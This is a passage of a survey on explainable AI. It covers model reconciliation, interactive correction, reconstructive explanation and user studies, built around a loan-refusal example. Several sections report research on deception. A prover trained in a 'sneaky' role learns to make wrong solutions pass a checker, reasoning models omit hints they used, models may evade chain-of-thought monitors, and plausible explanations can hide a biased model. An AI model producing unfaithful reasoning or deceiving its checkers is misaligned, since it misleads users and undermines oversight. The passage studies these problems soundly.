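A plan that is best given a planning program's information can look foolish to someone who has different information. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2017), Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before moving. To a person who doesn't know this, the extra steps look pointless.

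They define an explanation as a set of changes that bring the person's model into line with the program's on certain points, so that

cost of the program's plan = lowest cost of any plan, according to the person's updated model

The smallest such set is the "minimally complete" explanation. Suppose the bank uses a planning program to find the quickest way for the refused applicant to get her loan. She starts her new job soon.

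| Way to get the loan | What she believes | What the program's model contains |
|---|---|---|
| Apply with her job offer | 1 week | Not allowed |
| Name her brother as guarantor | 3 weeks | Not allowed |
| Join the bank's savings scheme | 8 weeks, but closed to new members | 26 weeks, and open |
| Wait for three payslips from the new job | 14 weeks | 14 weeks |

The program recommends waiting for the payslips, though she sees two ways that look faster. Her model differs from the program's on four points: the job offer, the guarantor, whether the savings scheme is open and how long it takes. To find the smallest explanation, the program tries correcting her model on one point at a time, then on two, and works out the best plan in the corrected model each time. No single correction is enough. If the program tells her only that the bank doesn't accept job offers, she will want to name her brother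 as guarantor. If it tells her about both job offers and guarantors, the best time she can see is 14 weeks, so the program can leave out the savings scheme.

But suppose a friend then tells her that the scheme is open. She still believes it takes 8 weeks, so the recommendation looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation "monotonic" if no further true fact about the program's model can undo it. The smallest monotonic explanation here has three points, because it adds that the scheme takes 26 weeks. Whether the third point is worth including depends on how likely she is to hear that the scheme is open.

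The method makes Miller's advice about selecting causes precise, but it requires the program to know what she believes. Chakraborti and colleagues start by assuming that it does. A real bank would have to guess, or wait for her to ask a question such as "Why can't my brother guarantee it?", which reveals one difference between her beliefs and the program's. The method also corrects only her beliefs, not the program's. If the bank started accepting guarantors last week and nobody updated the program, it would still tell her that her brother can't be one.

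False statements can be tempting because they can be shorter than true ones. The program could falsely tell her that the bank considers nobody until they have been in a new job for three months, which would rule out every faster way at once. The definition above doesn't allow this, because every change must match the program's own model. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discussed what happens without that restriction in *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* (2019).

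### Corrections that retrain the model

With a learned model, the user can't repair a rule as Davis did. In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues had the system explain each prediction in a form that the user could edit. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages by topic with a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that multiplies the odds from each word:

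odds of hockey = (hockey messages ÷ baseball messages) × (the ratio for each word in the message)

If the user has filed twice as many hockey messages as baseball messages, the odds start at 2 to 1 for hockey. If a new message contains "pitch", which is four times as common in baseball messages, the odds for hockey are multiplied by ¼, which makes them 2 to 1 for baseball. EluciDebug showed how the folder sizes and each word affected the prediction. Users could add or remove words, or change a word's importance, and see at once how the predictions changed. Kulesza and colleagues also insisted that the system always honour the user's feedback and let her undo it.

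In a test of EluciDebug with 77 people, some used the full system and the others used a version without explanations, which they could correct only by labelling more messages. People with the full system understood it 52 per cent better and could correct its mistakes up to twice as efficiently. This is good evidence for combining explanation with correction, but the conditions were favourable. The classifier was simple enough to explain with complete fidelity, and many people know which words belong to hockey and which to baseball. A loan officer may not be sure which of forty financial variables should matter.

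Teso and Kersting extended the idea to opaque models in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning* (2019). Their method, CAIPI, chooses an example on which the model has low confidence, predicts its label and explains the prediction with LIME. If the label is wrong, the user corrects it. If the label is right but the explanation highlights something irrelevant, the user marks that part. CAIPI then adds copies of the example to the training data, keeping the label but changing the marked part at random, so the model learns to ignore that part.

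They tested this on pictures of clothes with a telltale patch in the corner, much as Ross and colleagues had done with digits. In the test pictures the patch was no longer a reliable clue, and without corrections the network labelled only about 48 per cent correctly. With just one altered copy per training picture, it labelled more than 80 per cent correctly. The experiment shows that the network can use such corrections, but they came from a simulation that always knew the patch was irrelevant, so it doesn't show that people will supply them reliably.

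*Making Deep Neural Networks Right for the Right Scientific Reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to a real scientific problem, detecting disease in sugar beet leaves. Explanations showed that the network was relying partly on areas outside the leaf, and a plant scientist's corrections made it rely on the leaf itself. A scientist can easily see that the background is irrelevant. But if LIME's explanation misrepresents the model, the user may correct a fault the model doesn't have and leave the real one uncorrected.

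Raees, Meijerink and colleagues (2024) reviewed research on human-AI interaction in *From Explainable to Interactive AI* and found only a handful of studies in which users could change how the AI worked. Recent research was mostly about low-risk areas such as education and leisure, and a significant part of it was theoretical. They also warned that more interaction makes a system more vulnerable to users' mistakes.

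### Explanations that users help to build

Chaput and colleagues propose giving every decision system a separate explanation agent that learns from its users, so that users can correct the explanation as well as the system. When the refused applicant asks whether she is too poor for a loan, the agent says no and explains that the bank's data contain many more loans that people did not fully repay than loans they did, which made the risk too high under the regulations. The agent would store such exchanges, reuse them in similar cases, and pass them to the designers if the user wished.

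They write that they know of no published work that gave users the central role in explaining an expert system. TEIRESIAS came close, although its expert corrected the medical rules, not the explanations. Davis could check a new rule by running the consultation again and seeing whether it gave the right bacteria. An explanation agent that learns which answers satisfy people has no such check, so it may come to prefer plausible explanations to faithful ones. If it shares a popular but mistaken explanation with other users, the mistake will spread. The bank would have to test each new explanation against the model before letting the agent reuse it.

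In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller objects to systems that recommend one option and then explain why it is right. People tend either to accept the recommendation without much thought or to ignore it, and an explanation that only defends it does little to help them compare the alternatives. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the person decides which options to consider and the system provides evidence for and against each one, without necessarily recommending any. ATTENDING also started from the physician's ideas, but it responded by judging the whole plan.

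One way to measure such evidence is to compare how common a fact is when a hypothesis is true and when it is false:

weight of evidence = log₂(probability of the fact if the hypothesis is true ÷ probability if it is false)

Suppose the hypothesis is that the applicant will repay, and that 80 per cent of people who repaid had a clean record, compared with 40 per cent of those who didn't. Her clean record then has a weight of log₂ 2, or +1. If 30 per cent of those who repaid had a salary as low as hers, compared with 60 per cent of those who didn't, her salary has a weight of −1. If the two facts are independent within each group, the weights cancel out. A system that recommended refusal and cited only her salary would hide how close the decision was.

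Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of evidence in *Towards the New XAI*. People given the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI than people given a recommendation or only an explanation. They also rejected good advice slightly more often than those given a recommendation. The trial supports Miller's proposal, but the trade-off could change with a very accurate system, because withholding recommendations that are nearly always right will lead to some avoidable mistakes.

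In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked people to judge whether claims were true. People relied too much on a language model's explanations when these were wrong. Showing them arguments for and against each claim reduced this over-reliance, but people who saw both sides did not do significantly better than people who only read search results. A language model can write a convincing case for either side, whereas the weights in the loan example come from counting past loans.

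### Conversations with language models

Language models largely solved the problem that had led MYCIN's developers to keep control of the dialogue, so users can now ask questions in their own words at any time. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (2023), Slack, Krishna and colleagues used a language model only to interpret the question. If a user asks what would happen if the applicant earned 1500, TalkToModel translates the question into commands that change her salary and rerun the prediction. A separate program carries out the commands and puts the result into a template. SimXAI similarly leaves the explanations to separate functions.

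This design keeps the language model from inventing the result, but the model can still misinterpret the question. The answer should therefore state how the system interpreted the question, as TEIRESIAS did with the expert's rule. When Slack and colleagues tested TalkToModel on a disease-prediction task, 73 per cent of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a conventional point-and-click system, and 85 per cent of machine-learning professionals agreed that it was easier to use.

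People may prefer a conversation without making better decisions. He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) tested this with 306 people judging loan applications in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* Those who could converse about the AI's predictions understood the AI somewhat better and trusted it more than those who used a dashboard. But both groups followed its advice too often when it was wrong, and a more fluent version of the conversational interface, built on language models, made this worse. The researchers suspect that the explanations made people feel they understood the system more deeply than they did.

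In a trial without language models, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-Distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations on Human-AI Decision Making*, found that letting people interact with explanations made the AI seem more useful but improved decisions very little, and might have reinforced people's biases. Users who choose their own questions can pick ones that confirm what they already think.

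Conversation can help when the partner is good enough. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2024), Zhang, Yang and Li showed people fixed explanations of three image classifiers, then let them discuss the explanations with a human expert. After the discussion, people were better at choosing the most accurate classifier. The expert could notice and address misunderstandings that people hadn't asked about. Most conversational systems respond only to questions, so they give little help to people who don't know they have misunderstood.

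In *Because We Have LLMs, We Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025), Kim, Hewitt and colleagues propose that language models should take over this part of the expert's role. A model would actively teach people about itself over many turns, building a mental model of the user, finding out what she has misunderstood and choosing its next explanation accordingly. Kim and colleagues hope that people could learn concepts from AI systems that no human yet has. Some evidence suggests this is possible. In 2023, Schut, Kim and colleagues extracted new ideas from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then solved related positions better. But the researchers chose the examples, and AlphaZero did not converse with the grandmasters.

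A serious difficulty with explanation by dialogue is that a language model may be unable to describe accurately how it reached an answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives a simple example. It traces how Claude added 36 and 59, and shows that one process estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the calculation, it described carrying the one, the method taught in schools. A longer conversation about that answer would not have helped the user understand how Claude had added the numbers.

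A deceptive model would be a worse problem, because knowing what the user believes would help it deceive her as well as teach her. Kim and colleagues accept that their approach is less suitable for high-stakes safety work with models that may be deceptive, where researchers should also examine a model's internal activity. To combine the two methods, a user could ask Claude how it added the numbers, then use a separate tool to check its explanation against the network's internal activity.

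Kim and colleagues also recognize that such conversations are hard to evaluate, because the user's replies shape the explanation, so each user gets a different one. A developer can still compare the results by giving all users the same new cases afterwards and asking them to predict the model's decisions. The applicant who thinks she is too poor to borrow would predict a refusal at any salary she could hope to earn, and the bank would know that its explanation had failed, even if she had said she understood it.

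## Choosing when the readers' needs conflict

In a dialogue, the loan officer can ask for more detail when he wants it, so the system doesn't have to guess how much to tell him. But some needs conflict however long the conversation lasts. An explanation that follows a program's steps exactly may be too complicated for the person who has to act on it, while the one that is easiest to understand may describe steps the program never took.

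### A separate story for the user

Wick and Thompson (1992) chose the easier account. In *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, they argue that ordinary explanation facilities suit the engineers who maintain an expert system far better than the people who use it, because the explanations are little more than a trace. Their program REX puts into practice an idea from their earlier paper *Reconstructive Explanation* (1989): it builds a new account for the user after the expert system has finished. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the steps:

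1. The expert system solves the problem and outputs a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues to pass on.
3. An explanation module searches its own store of knowledge for concepts that connect those clues with the conclusion.
4. Another module turns the result into English.

In Wick and Thompson's example, the expert system works out why a concrete dam is under too much load. REX's account starts with soil eroding from under the dam. The erosion breaks the drainage pipes, so water drains slowly, pressure builds up underneath and the dam slides downstream. An engineer can follow this easily, even if the expert system tested its rules in a different order.

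Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, defends the method by comparing it with what human experts do. An expert remembers only part of how she solved a problem, so when asked to explain it, she fills the gaps with other knowledge, such as material from textbooks. Wick suggests that this freedom may be part of why people explain so well. He also thinks the method can benefit the expert system, because a separate attempt to justify rules it has learned from experience may reveal exceptions that the learning program missed.

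Swartout and Moore took the opposite position in *Explanation in Second Generation Expert Systems* (1993). They required an explanation to be faithful to the system's reasoning, understandable, and sufficient to answer the user's questions. Producing it should add little to the work of building the system and should not slow the system down. *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) puts fidelity first on a similar list because users won't trust an explanation unless it reflects what the system knows and does, and because prewritten text can go out of date, as Swartout had already objected. Moore and Paris therefore wanted the explanation to come directly from the knowledge the system uses to solve problems.

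REX doesn't use prewritten text, but its second store of knowledge can go out of date in the same way. If the bank replaced its limit of 1500 and nobody updated the explanation module, the module would keep building sensible arguments from the old figure.

Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, ask whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. Their program RIETO explains plans for cutting metal parts on a lathe without using a trace of the planning program's reasoning. They accept that developers need a trace to check whether the system works correctly, but argue that a machinist mainly needs to know whether the plan is good. The planning program may have had to ignore some relevant knowledge to find any plan at all, whereas RIETO examines one detail at a time and can use everything in the knowledge base. Kühn and Birk therefore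 consider it reasonable to assume that RIETO's arguments point to a better plan than the planner's own, but they don't test this assumption.

They also say that their method is not biased towards the planner's solution, which is only partly true. When a user asks "why?" about a cutting speed, RIETO finds the rules about cutting speed that apply to this part and keeps those that agree with the plan. Suppose the plan sets the speed at 500, one rule recommends less than 600 and another recommends more than 700. The answer to "why?" contains only the first rule. To see the second, the user has to ask another question, such as "why not 800?", which brings up the arguments for both speeds, or "info?", which lists every rule that applies. If no rule supports the plan, RIETO reports that it can't justify the value and lists the rules that suggest a different one, whereas MYCIN's trace could not have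 criticized MYCIN in this way.

The loan applicant needs a faithful explanation more than the machinist does. The machinist wants a well-cut shaft, and a good independent argument for the cutting speed helps him get one, however the planner chose that speed. The applicant wants a different decision from the same model. If it refused her because of her postcode but a reconstruction cites her salary, she may change jobs and still be refused. A developer repairing the model and a lawyer contesting its decision also need to know how it reached that decision. The bank should give all three a faithful explanation and label any reconstruction as a separate argument for the result.

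Fennel and Johannes propose a compromise in *An Architecture for Rule Based System Explanation*. The explanation need not reflect all of the system's reasoning, but it should give at least a "feeling" for how the problem is organized and how the system searched for an answer. This would suit a student, but it is too vague for the loan applicant because it won't tell her what to change.

### Leaving things out and getting things wrong

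A faithful explanation can leave things out, which makes the choice less stark. XPLAIN, for example, hid its bookkeeping steps without inventing any others. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes soundness from completeness. An explanation is sound to the extent that what it tells the user is true of the system, and complete to the extent that it covers the whole system.

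"A low income reduces the score" is a sound but very incomplete description of the bank's small loan model. "The model gives a fixed number of points for income and a fixed number for a clean record" covers both inputs but is unsound, because the effect of income depends on the record. LIME's weighted sum had the same fault.

Kulesza and colleagues varied the soundness and completeness of a music recommender's explanations. Completeness mattered more for people's mental models, but participants also found very unsound explanations more mentally demanding, although simplifying is supposed to save effort. Presumably they had to reconcile the simple account with songs that didn't fit it. The study is weak evidence for giving a loan applicant a complete but partly false account, because it had only 17 participants spread over four versions, and a bad song wastes only three minutes of the listener's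 time.

For most readers, leaving things out is safer than getting them wrong, because they can ask about a gap if they notice it but have no reason to ask about a false statement that sounds right. Even an incomplete explanation should contain enough for the reader to disagree with it. The LISP program advises replacing SETQ with SETF for easier maintenance. Paris acknowledges that some programmers will disagree with this advice and says that this is why they need to see the reason. If a reconstruction had found a more persuasive argument for SETF, a sceptical programmer might have accepted the advice without learning what it was based on.

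### The human window

Sometimes a system has no faithful explanation short enough for a person to follow, because its method contains nothing a person would recognize as an idea. Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, studied this with chess endgames. Van Emden and Vellino retell his best-known example in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*.

In the chess ending of king and queen against king and rook, the side with the queen can nearly always force a win. Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the best move for both sides in every position and stored the results in a table of about 4 million entries. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, two International Masters, Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day, tried to win with the queen against a program that used the table to defend with the rook. Masters could ordinarily count on winning this ending against any human, but Berliner and Day failed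 repeatedly. They wanted to know the main ideas behind the defence. Neither the program nor Thompson could explain these, because the table contained only moves.

Anyone can use such a table by looking up the position and playing the move, but nobody can learn from it why the move is good. A person can understand and check the method of a program that knows only the rules of chess and searches every continuation, but can't carry it out, since most positions are many moves from the end. Michie called the first kind human-executable and the second human-intelligible. Programs between these two kinds may be both, and he called this overlap the "human window".

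One way to reach the window is to divide the ending into stages, each with a goal such as driving the enemy king to the edge of the board. This also reduces the search. If there are ten possible moves at each turn and the win takes twelve turns, searching to the end means examining 10¹², or a trillion, lines of play. Searching three stages of four turns each means examining 3 × 10⁴, or 30,000. Another way is to start from the table, group the positions that call for the same move, and describe each group with a rule that people can understand.

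Michie held that programs across this range can be equally correct and differ only in how much they calculate and how much they store. If so, a readable program needn't play any worse. Van Emden and Vellino also argue that programs with humanlike concepts are the most efficient, because both extremes waste resources. They admit that the saving is theoretical for this ending, since even the cheapest computer can hold the whole table. For the full game, a table would need an entry for each of roughly 10⁵⁰ positions, but nobody has shown that a program can play at the highest level using only concepts that people can follow.

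People can also learn new ideas. The grandmaster Walter Browne failed to beat Thompson's table at first, but won on his second attempt after studying the ending. More recently, grandmasters have learned new ideas from AlphaZero. The window for a task therefore depends partly on how much time someone is willing to spend learning.

A program that works outside the window can cause problems even when it performs well. In the 1970s the Dutch steel company Hoogovens put a rolling mill under computer control and kept its operators on to take over in case something went wrong. The computer was more accurate than the operators, but they couldn't make sense of how the line behaved. At first they were tempted to intervene when it was running as intended, and once they had learned to stand back, they failed to intervene when they were needed. Michie concluded that people generally can't supervise a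 program designed only for performance. Van Emden and Vellino take the story from a 1977 magazine report, so it illustrates the problem more than it measures it, but the operators' difficulty is plausible.

Experts are little help in designing a readable program because they often can't describe their own skill. Michie (1990), in *Lighthill 17 years on*, gives the example of a typist who can type the alphabet in seconds but needs several minutes to write the letters on a blank diagram of the keyboard. He recommends recording experts' decisions and having a program work out rules from them. The resulting system can often justify its decisions more fully than the expert can, which he calls "superarticulacy". But the rules, like TREPAN's trees for neural networks, show only a way to produce the same decisions, and the expert's brain may work quite differently. The rules also may not be readable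 as a whole. Michie cites an industrial system with more than 30,000 of them. A person could presumably read most of these one at a time, but nobody could hold them all in mind.

A bank or factory should accept some loss of performance to keep its system understandable if a person has to supervise or overrule it. It has less reason to accept that loss if a program can check each result, as it can with a proof that people can't follow.

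### A convincing account of a biased model

The loan officer might find an explanation easy to follow, agree with every word and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg warn about this in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which separates plausibility (how convincing an explanation is to people) from fidelity (how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning). Asking people whether an explanation is good, or comparing it with reasons that people wrote, measures only its plausibility, because people can't judge fidelity by looking at an explanation unless they already know how the model works.

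Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020) showed in *"How Do I Fool You?"* that a plausible explanation can mislead people into trusting a harmful model. They took a model for bail decisions that relied on race and gender, and produced explanations that reproduced its decisions very accurately from other facts about the defendant. This is possible because some of those facts, such as where somebody lives, can be closely related to race. Among people with legal training, those who saw explanations without race and gender were much more willing to trust the model.

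The misleading explanations had high fidelity by the measure Craven and Shavlik used for TREPAN, which is how often the explanation and the model agree. They fail the stricter definition because they don't describe what the model computed. A high agreement score for a bank's explanation therefore doesn't show that the model is free of discrimination. To check for that, the bank has to run the model on pairs of applications that differ only in the sensitive fact and see whether the result changes.

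A false but convincing explanation is sometimes harmless. Clancey's medical students remembered a sound rule by imagining bacteria eating glucose, which did no harm because they already had good reason to accept the rule. The people in the bail study, however, were using the explanation to decide whether to trust the model, so a false one could take away their only reason not to trust it.

### Solutions written for a small checker

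Language models can write an explanation for any reader, and developers can train them to write for a particular one. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tried this with school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. When they trained a model only to get the right answer, its solutions became harder to follow. People checking them against the clock made nearly twice as many mistakes as with less heavily trained solutions. The researchers then added a reader to the training:

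1. A small model, the verifier, learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. A large model, the prover, writes solutions in one of two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
3. The verifier trains again on the new solutions, including the ones that fooled it, and the process repeats.

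The helpful solutions also became easier for people to check, though no person took part in this training. Some of the same things evidently help a small program and a hurried person, such as not having to fill in missing steps. However, the model's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely for correct answers.

People also became worse at spotting errors in the sneaky solutions as training went on. The sneaky role was meant to make the verifier harder to fool, and nobody would use it to write solutions for customers. But this result shows that a model can learn to make wrong work look right to a person by practising on a small program. The method also requires knowing the correct answers during training, which is much easier for school mathematics than for a legal opinion.

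DeepSeek met a simpler version of the conflict in 2025. The Chinese company trained a model called R1-Zero by rewarding correct answers and the required format, and its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers added a reward for consistency:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

If 90 of every 100 words in the reasoning are in English, the reward is 0.9. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly lowered performance but that people preferred the result. The reward makes reasoning readable only in a narrow sense, since fluent but meaningless English would score 1.

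Readable reasoning also may not reflect how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to questions and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Both models are now old, but the result shows that developers can't assume a model's written reasoning is faithful to how it reached its answer.

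Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) replied in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* that how much a reader can learn from a model's written reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, so its text may be a rationalization. When the task is hard enough that the model has to work through it in writing, the text is part of the computation, and a reader can learn much more from it. This distinction is useful, but what counts as hard keeps changing as newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Developers should also be careful about using a reader's verdict on the reasoning as a training signal, because doing so can make the reasoning less informative.

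A developer could avoid some of the loss in accuracy by using Wick and Thompson's reconstruction, letting the model reason in whatever form works best and then having it write a clean solution for the reader. This works well for a mathematics problem, because the reader can check the solution without caring how the model found it. A clean explanation written afterwards is of very little use if the question is whether race affected a loan decision.

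### One refusal in three versions

The bank's small loan model is simple enough to show what different readers would receive. For the auditing program, the bank stores a record in a fixed format:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Application | 20417 |
| Salary | 1200 |
| Source of salary | payroll record, 3 February |
| Income category | low (below 1500) |
| Repayment record | clean |
| Model version | 4.2 |
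| Rules version | 17 |
| Score | 0.4 |
| Pass mark | 0.5 |
| Result | refused |

The program can rerun version 4.2 of the model, confirm the score and compare it with the pass mark. This requires the bank to keep the old versions of the model as well as their version numbers.

The applicant receives a letter:

> We refused your application because your salary is 1200 and we require at least 1500. Your clean repayment record could not make up the difference. We would have approved this application if your salary had been 1500. If we have your salary wrong, please send us a recent payslip.

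The second sentence prevents a misunderstanding. Her record raised her score, so a feature attribution could truthfully give her credit for it, and she might conclude that an even longer clean record would get her the loan. But in this model every applicant with a sufficient income passes and every applicant with a low income fails, whatever their record. The record changes the score and never the decision. (The bank may not have intended this. Its auditing program could discover it by running all four types of applicant, but not by checking applications one at a time.)

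The loan officer, with the applicant beside him, enters the salary of 1600 that she will earn from March. The system replies that she would pass with this salary if everything else stayed the same, and reminds him that the payroll record still shows 1200. He then asks about a smaller loan. The correct answer is that the amount makes no difference, because the model doesn't use it. A language model answering on its own might well give the plausible but false reply that a smaller loan would improve her chances. When he returns to the salary, the system still has the figure of 1600. If he finds that somebody mistyped her present salary, he can correct it, and the system runs the model again and stores the old figure, the new one and his name for the auditing program.

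| Reader | What the version leaves out | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing program | Why the limit is 1500, and what the applicant could change | It approves a correct application of a bad rule |
| Applicant | The score, the versions and the reason for the limit | She can't tell whether the bank treated other people the same way |
| Loan officer | Whatever he doesn't ask about | He asks only questions that favour the answer he wants |

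### One shared explanation or several from one record

The bank could give everybody the same explanation. For this model, the four possible scores and the applicant's details would fit on half a page that a program could process and most people could read. The applicant and the officer could also point to the same line. A shared explanation is probably best for a model this small, perhaps with a sentence at the top telling the applicant what she needs to know. If the model had forty inputs, the page would be too long for the applicant to read easily and would still leave out details the auditor needs.

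If departments write separate explanations, each can suit its reader, but the texts will become inconsistent. After a change in the rules, the letter might give one limit and the officer's screen another. It is better to generate all the versions from a common record. Wallis and Shortliffe did this on a small scale, generating explanations for novices and experts from one causal chain.

Barzilay and colleagues designed such a record for the Security Assistant, a program that recommends ways to protect computer systems. They studied how an expert explained the program's reasoning to non-experts, and based the record on the concepts the expert used, such as attacks, damage and defences. The record marks how important each item is, so the system can produce texts of different lengths. The Security Assistant fills in the record while it reasons, so the explanation component doesn't have to work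 out its own route to the conclusion, as REX does.

Two kinds of text were produced from the same record. One is a single sentence recommending a security measure for a site, followed by links to questions such as which damage the measure prevents. The other is a paragraph that traces the whole chain from the measure to the damage. The measure prevents illegal local logins. Such a login could give an intruder access to a data file, which he could then modify to substitute false data. An engineer in a hurry can read just the sentence, and one who doubts the recommendation can read the paragraph.

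However, their record would not be enough for an auditor. It stores a simple link between a defence and the damage it prevents. The program uses a five-part link that also covers where the defence is, where it works and which other kinds of damage would cancel it. Barzilay and colleagues simplified the link because people think in simpler relations, but an auditor would want to know what could defeat the defence. The bank should therefore use the auditing program's record as the common one, add the justification for the limit, and derive the simpler versions from this record.

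A program can then check each letter against the record and stop any that gives a wrong salary or limit. It can't easily judge whether a letter leaves out something that matters, because that depends on what the applicant will do next. Suppose the bank plans to raise the limit to 1700 in April. Her letter is still accurate, but she might take a job that pays 1500, apply again in May and be refused again. To warn her, the bank would have to include planned changes in the record, although the auditing program doesn't need them to check today's decision.

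## Testing whether an explanation helps

By checking a letter against its record, the bank can confirm that the salary and the limit are correct, but not that the applicant will understand the letter or do anything sensible after reading it. To find that out, the bank has to give the explanation to readers, watch what they do with it, and compare them with similar readers who received no explanation.

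### What to measure for each reader

Programs are the easiest readers to test. A proof checker accepts or rejects certificates, and the tester should damage some of them and count how many of those the checker rejects, because a faulty checker that accepted everything would pass a test with only good certificates. For a program that repairs faults, such as the Critic, testers can measure how often it finds the real cause of planted faults. For a program that learns, they can measure how much its accuracy improves on new cases, as in the tests with student models.

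For people, Mueller, Veinott and colleagues (2021), in *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, list several things to measure. A researcher can score an explanation against a checklist without involving any users, or ask users how satisfied they are. Neither shows that the explanation is of any use, which takes a task:

- **Prediction:** the person sees new cases and says what the system will do.
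- **Decisions:** the person decides real or realistic cases with the system's advice, and the researcher counts the correct ones.
- **Learning:** the researcher takes the system away and sees how well the person does alone.

When a person and a system work together, the usual test is whether the pair does better than either does alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues call this complementary performance in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020). If the loan program makes fewer mistakes alone than with the officer's help, a bank that cares only about accuracy should let it work alone.

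### More trust and worse decisions

Suppose the officer decides 100 applications with advice from a program that is right about 70 of them. Working alone, he would get 75 right.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice he accepts (out of 70) | 60 | 66 |
| Wrong advice he rejects (out of 30) | 20 | 8 |
| All advice he accepts (out of 100) | 70 | 88 |
| Correct decisions (out of 100) | 80 | 74 |

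With explanations he accepts far more of the advice, and he would probably report that he trusts the program more. But he makes six more mistakes. Without explanations the pair did better than either partner alone, and with them he would do better to ignore the program. What the bank wants is appropriate reliance, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice, so it has to count the two separately:

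correct decisions = (share of advice that is right × share of right advice accepted) + (share that is wrong × share of wrong advice rejected)

The same explanations could look good in another trial. If the program were right 95 times out of 100 and the officer accepted and rejected advice at the same rates as before, his correct decisions would rise from about 85 to 91, though the program alone would get 95. An experimenter can therefore change the result just by choosing how often the advice is wrong. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* describes an extreme case, a trial in which all the advice was correct, and acknowledges that agreeing with incorrect advice has different implications. In such a trial, anything that makes clinicians more likely to accept advice will improve their accuracy.

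Even a fair comparison between explanations and none doesn't show that the content of the explanations made the difference, because any extra text may reassure people or slow them down. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a way to test this. In ten cases, the researchers shuffled the factors and their contributions in the explanations given to clinicians choosing insulin doses, without telling the clinicians. If people do just as well with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the content isn't helping them.

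### What the expert-system experiments measured

Teach and Shortliffe's survey had shown that physicians wanted explanations, but had not examined how explanations would affect their judgement. Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated expert system. The system offered a trace, a justification or an account of its strategy, the kinds of knowledge that Clancey had separated in MYCIN. Explanations made the advice more acceptable to the auditors, and justifications were the most effective at changing their minds.

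This supports the effort that Clancey and Swartout put into recording justifications, though the study had only 20 participants. It also doesn't show whether the auditors' beliefs became more accurate, which is what an audit firm would most want to know. A good justification of a bad conclusion might have persuaded them too. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to carry over to fields where nobody can readily verify whether a decision is correct. In such fields, a study can measure how far people's beliefs move, but not easily whether they move towards the truth.

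*An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation*, a dissertation, also found that justifications broadly affected users' opinions, including how easy they thought the system was to use. This is a reason for caution about ratings in general, since people who like one feature may rate everything else higher. The dissertation also compared explanations that appeared automatically with those shown on request, and found that having to press a single key may affect whether a user looks at an explanation.

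*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993) measured how explanations affected decisions. Subjects diagnosed problems in anaesthesia with the help of a belief network, a program that calculates how likely each cause is from the evidence. Those who also received explanations made more accurate diagnoses, were more confident in them, and were more critical of the network. These results are much better evidence that explanations help than a rise in acceptance would be, because they suggest that people used the explanations to judge the network's advice.

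### Understanding a model and using it badly

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of what a simple system did, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested how well they understood it. Explanations of why the system had done something led to better understanding and more trust. Explanations of why it had not done something else led to lower understanding, though people still performed adequately.

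Miller's review holds that people want explanations that contrast one outcome with another, which might suggest the opposite result. But the explanations here came automatically, so someone who read why the system had not done B may never have expected B. A "why not" explanation probably helps most when someone has asked for it.

The largest study of whether understanding leads to better decisions is *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Everyone with a model saw the same apartments and the same predictions, and only the presentation varied. The model used either two or eight facts about each apartment, and participants either could or could not see its arithmetic.

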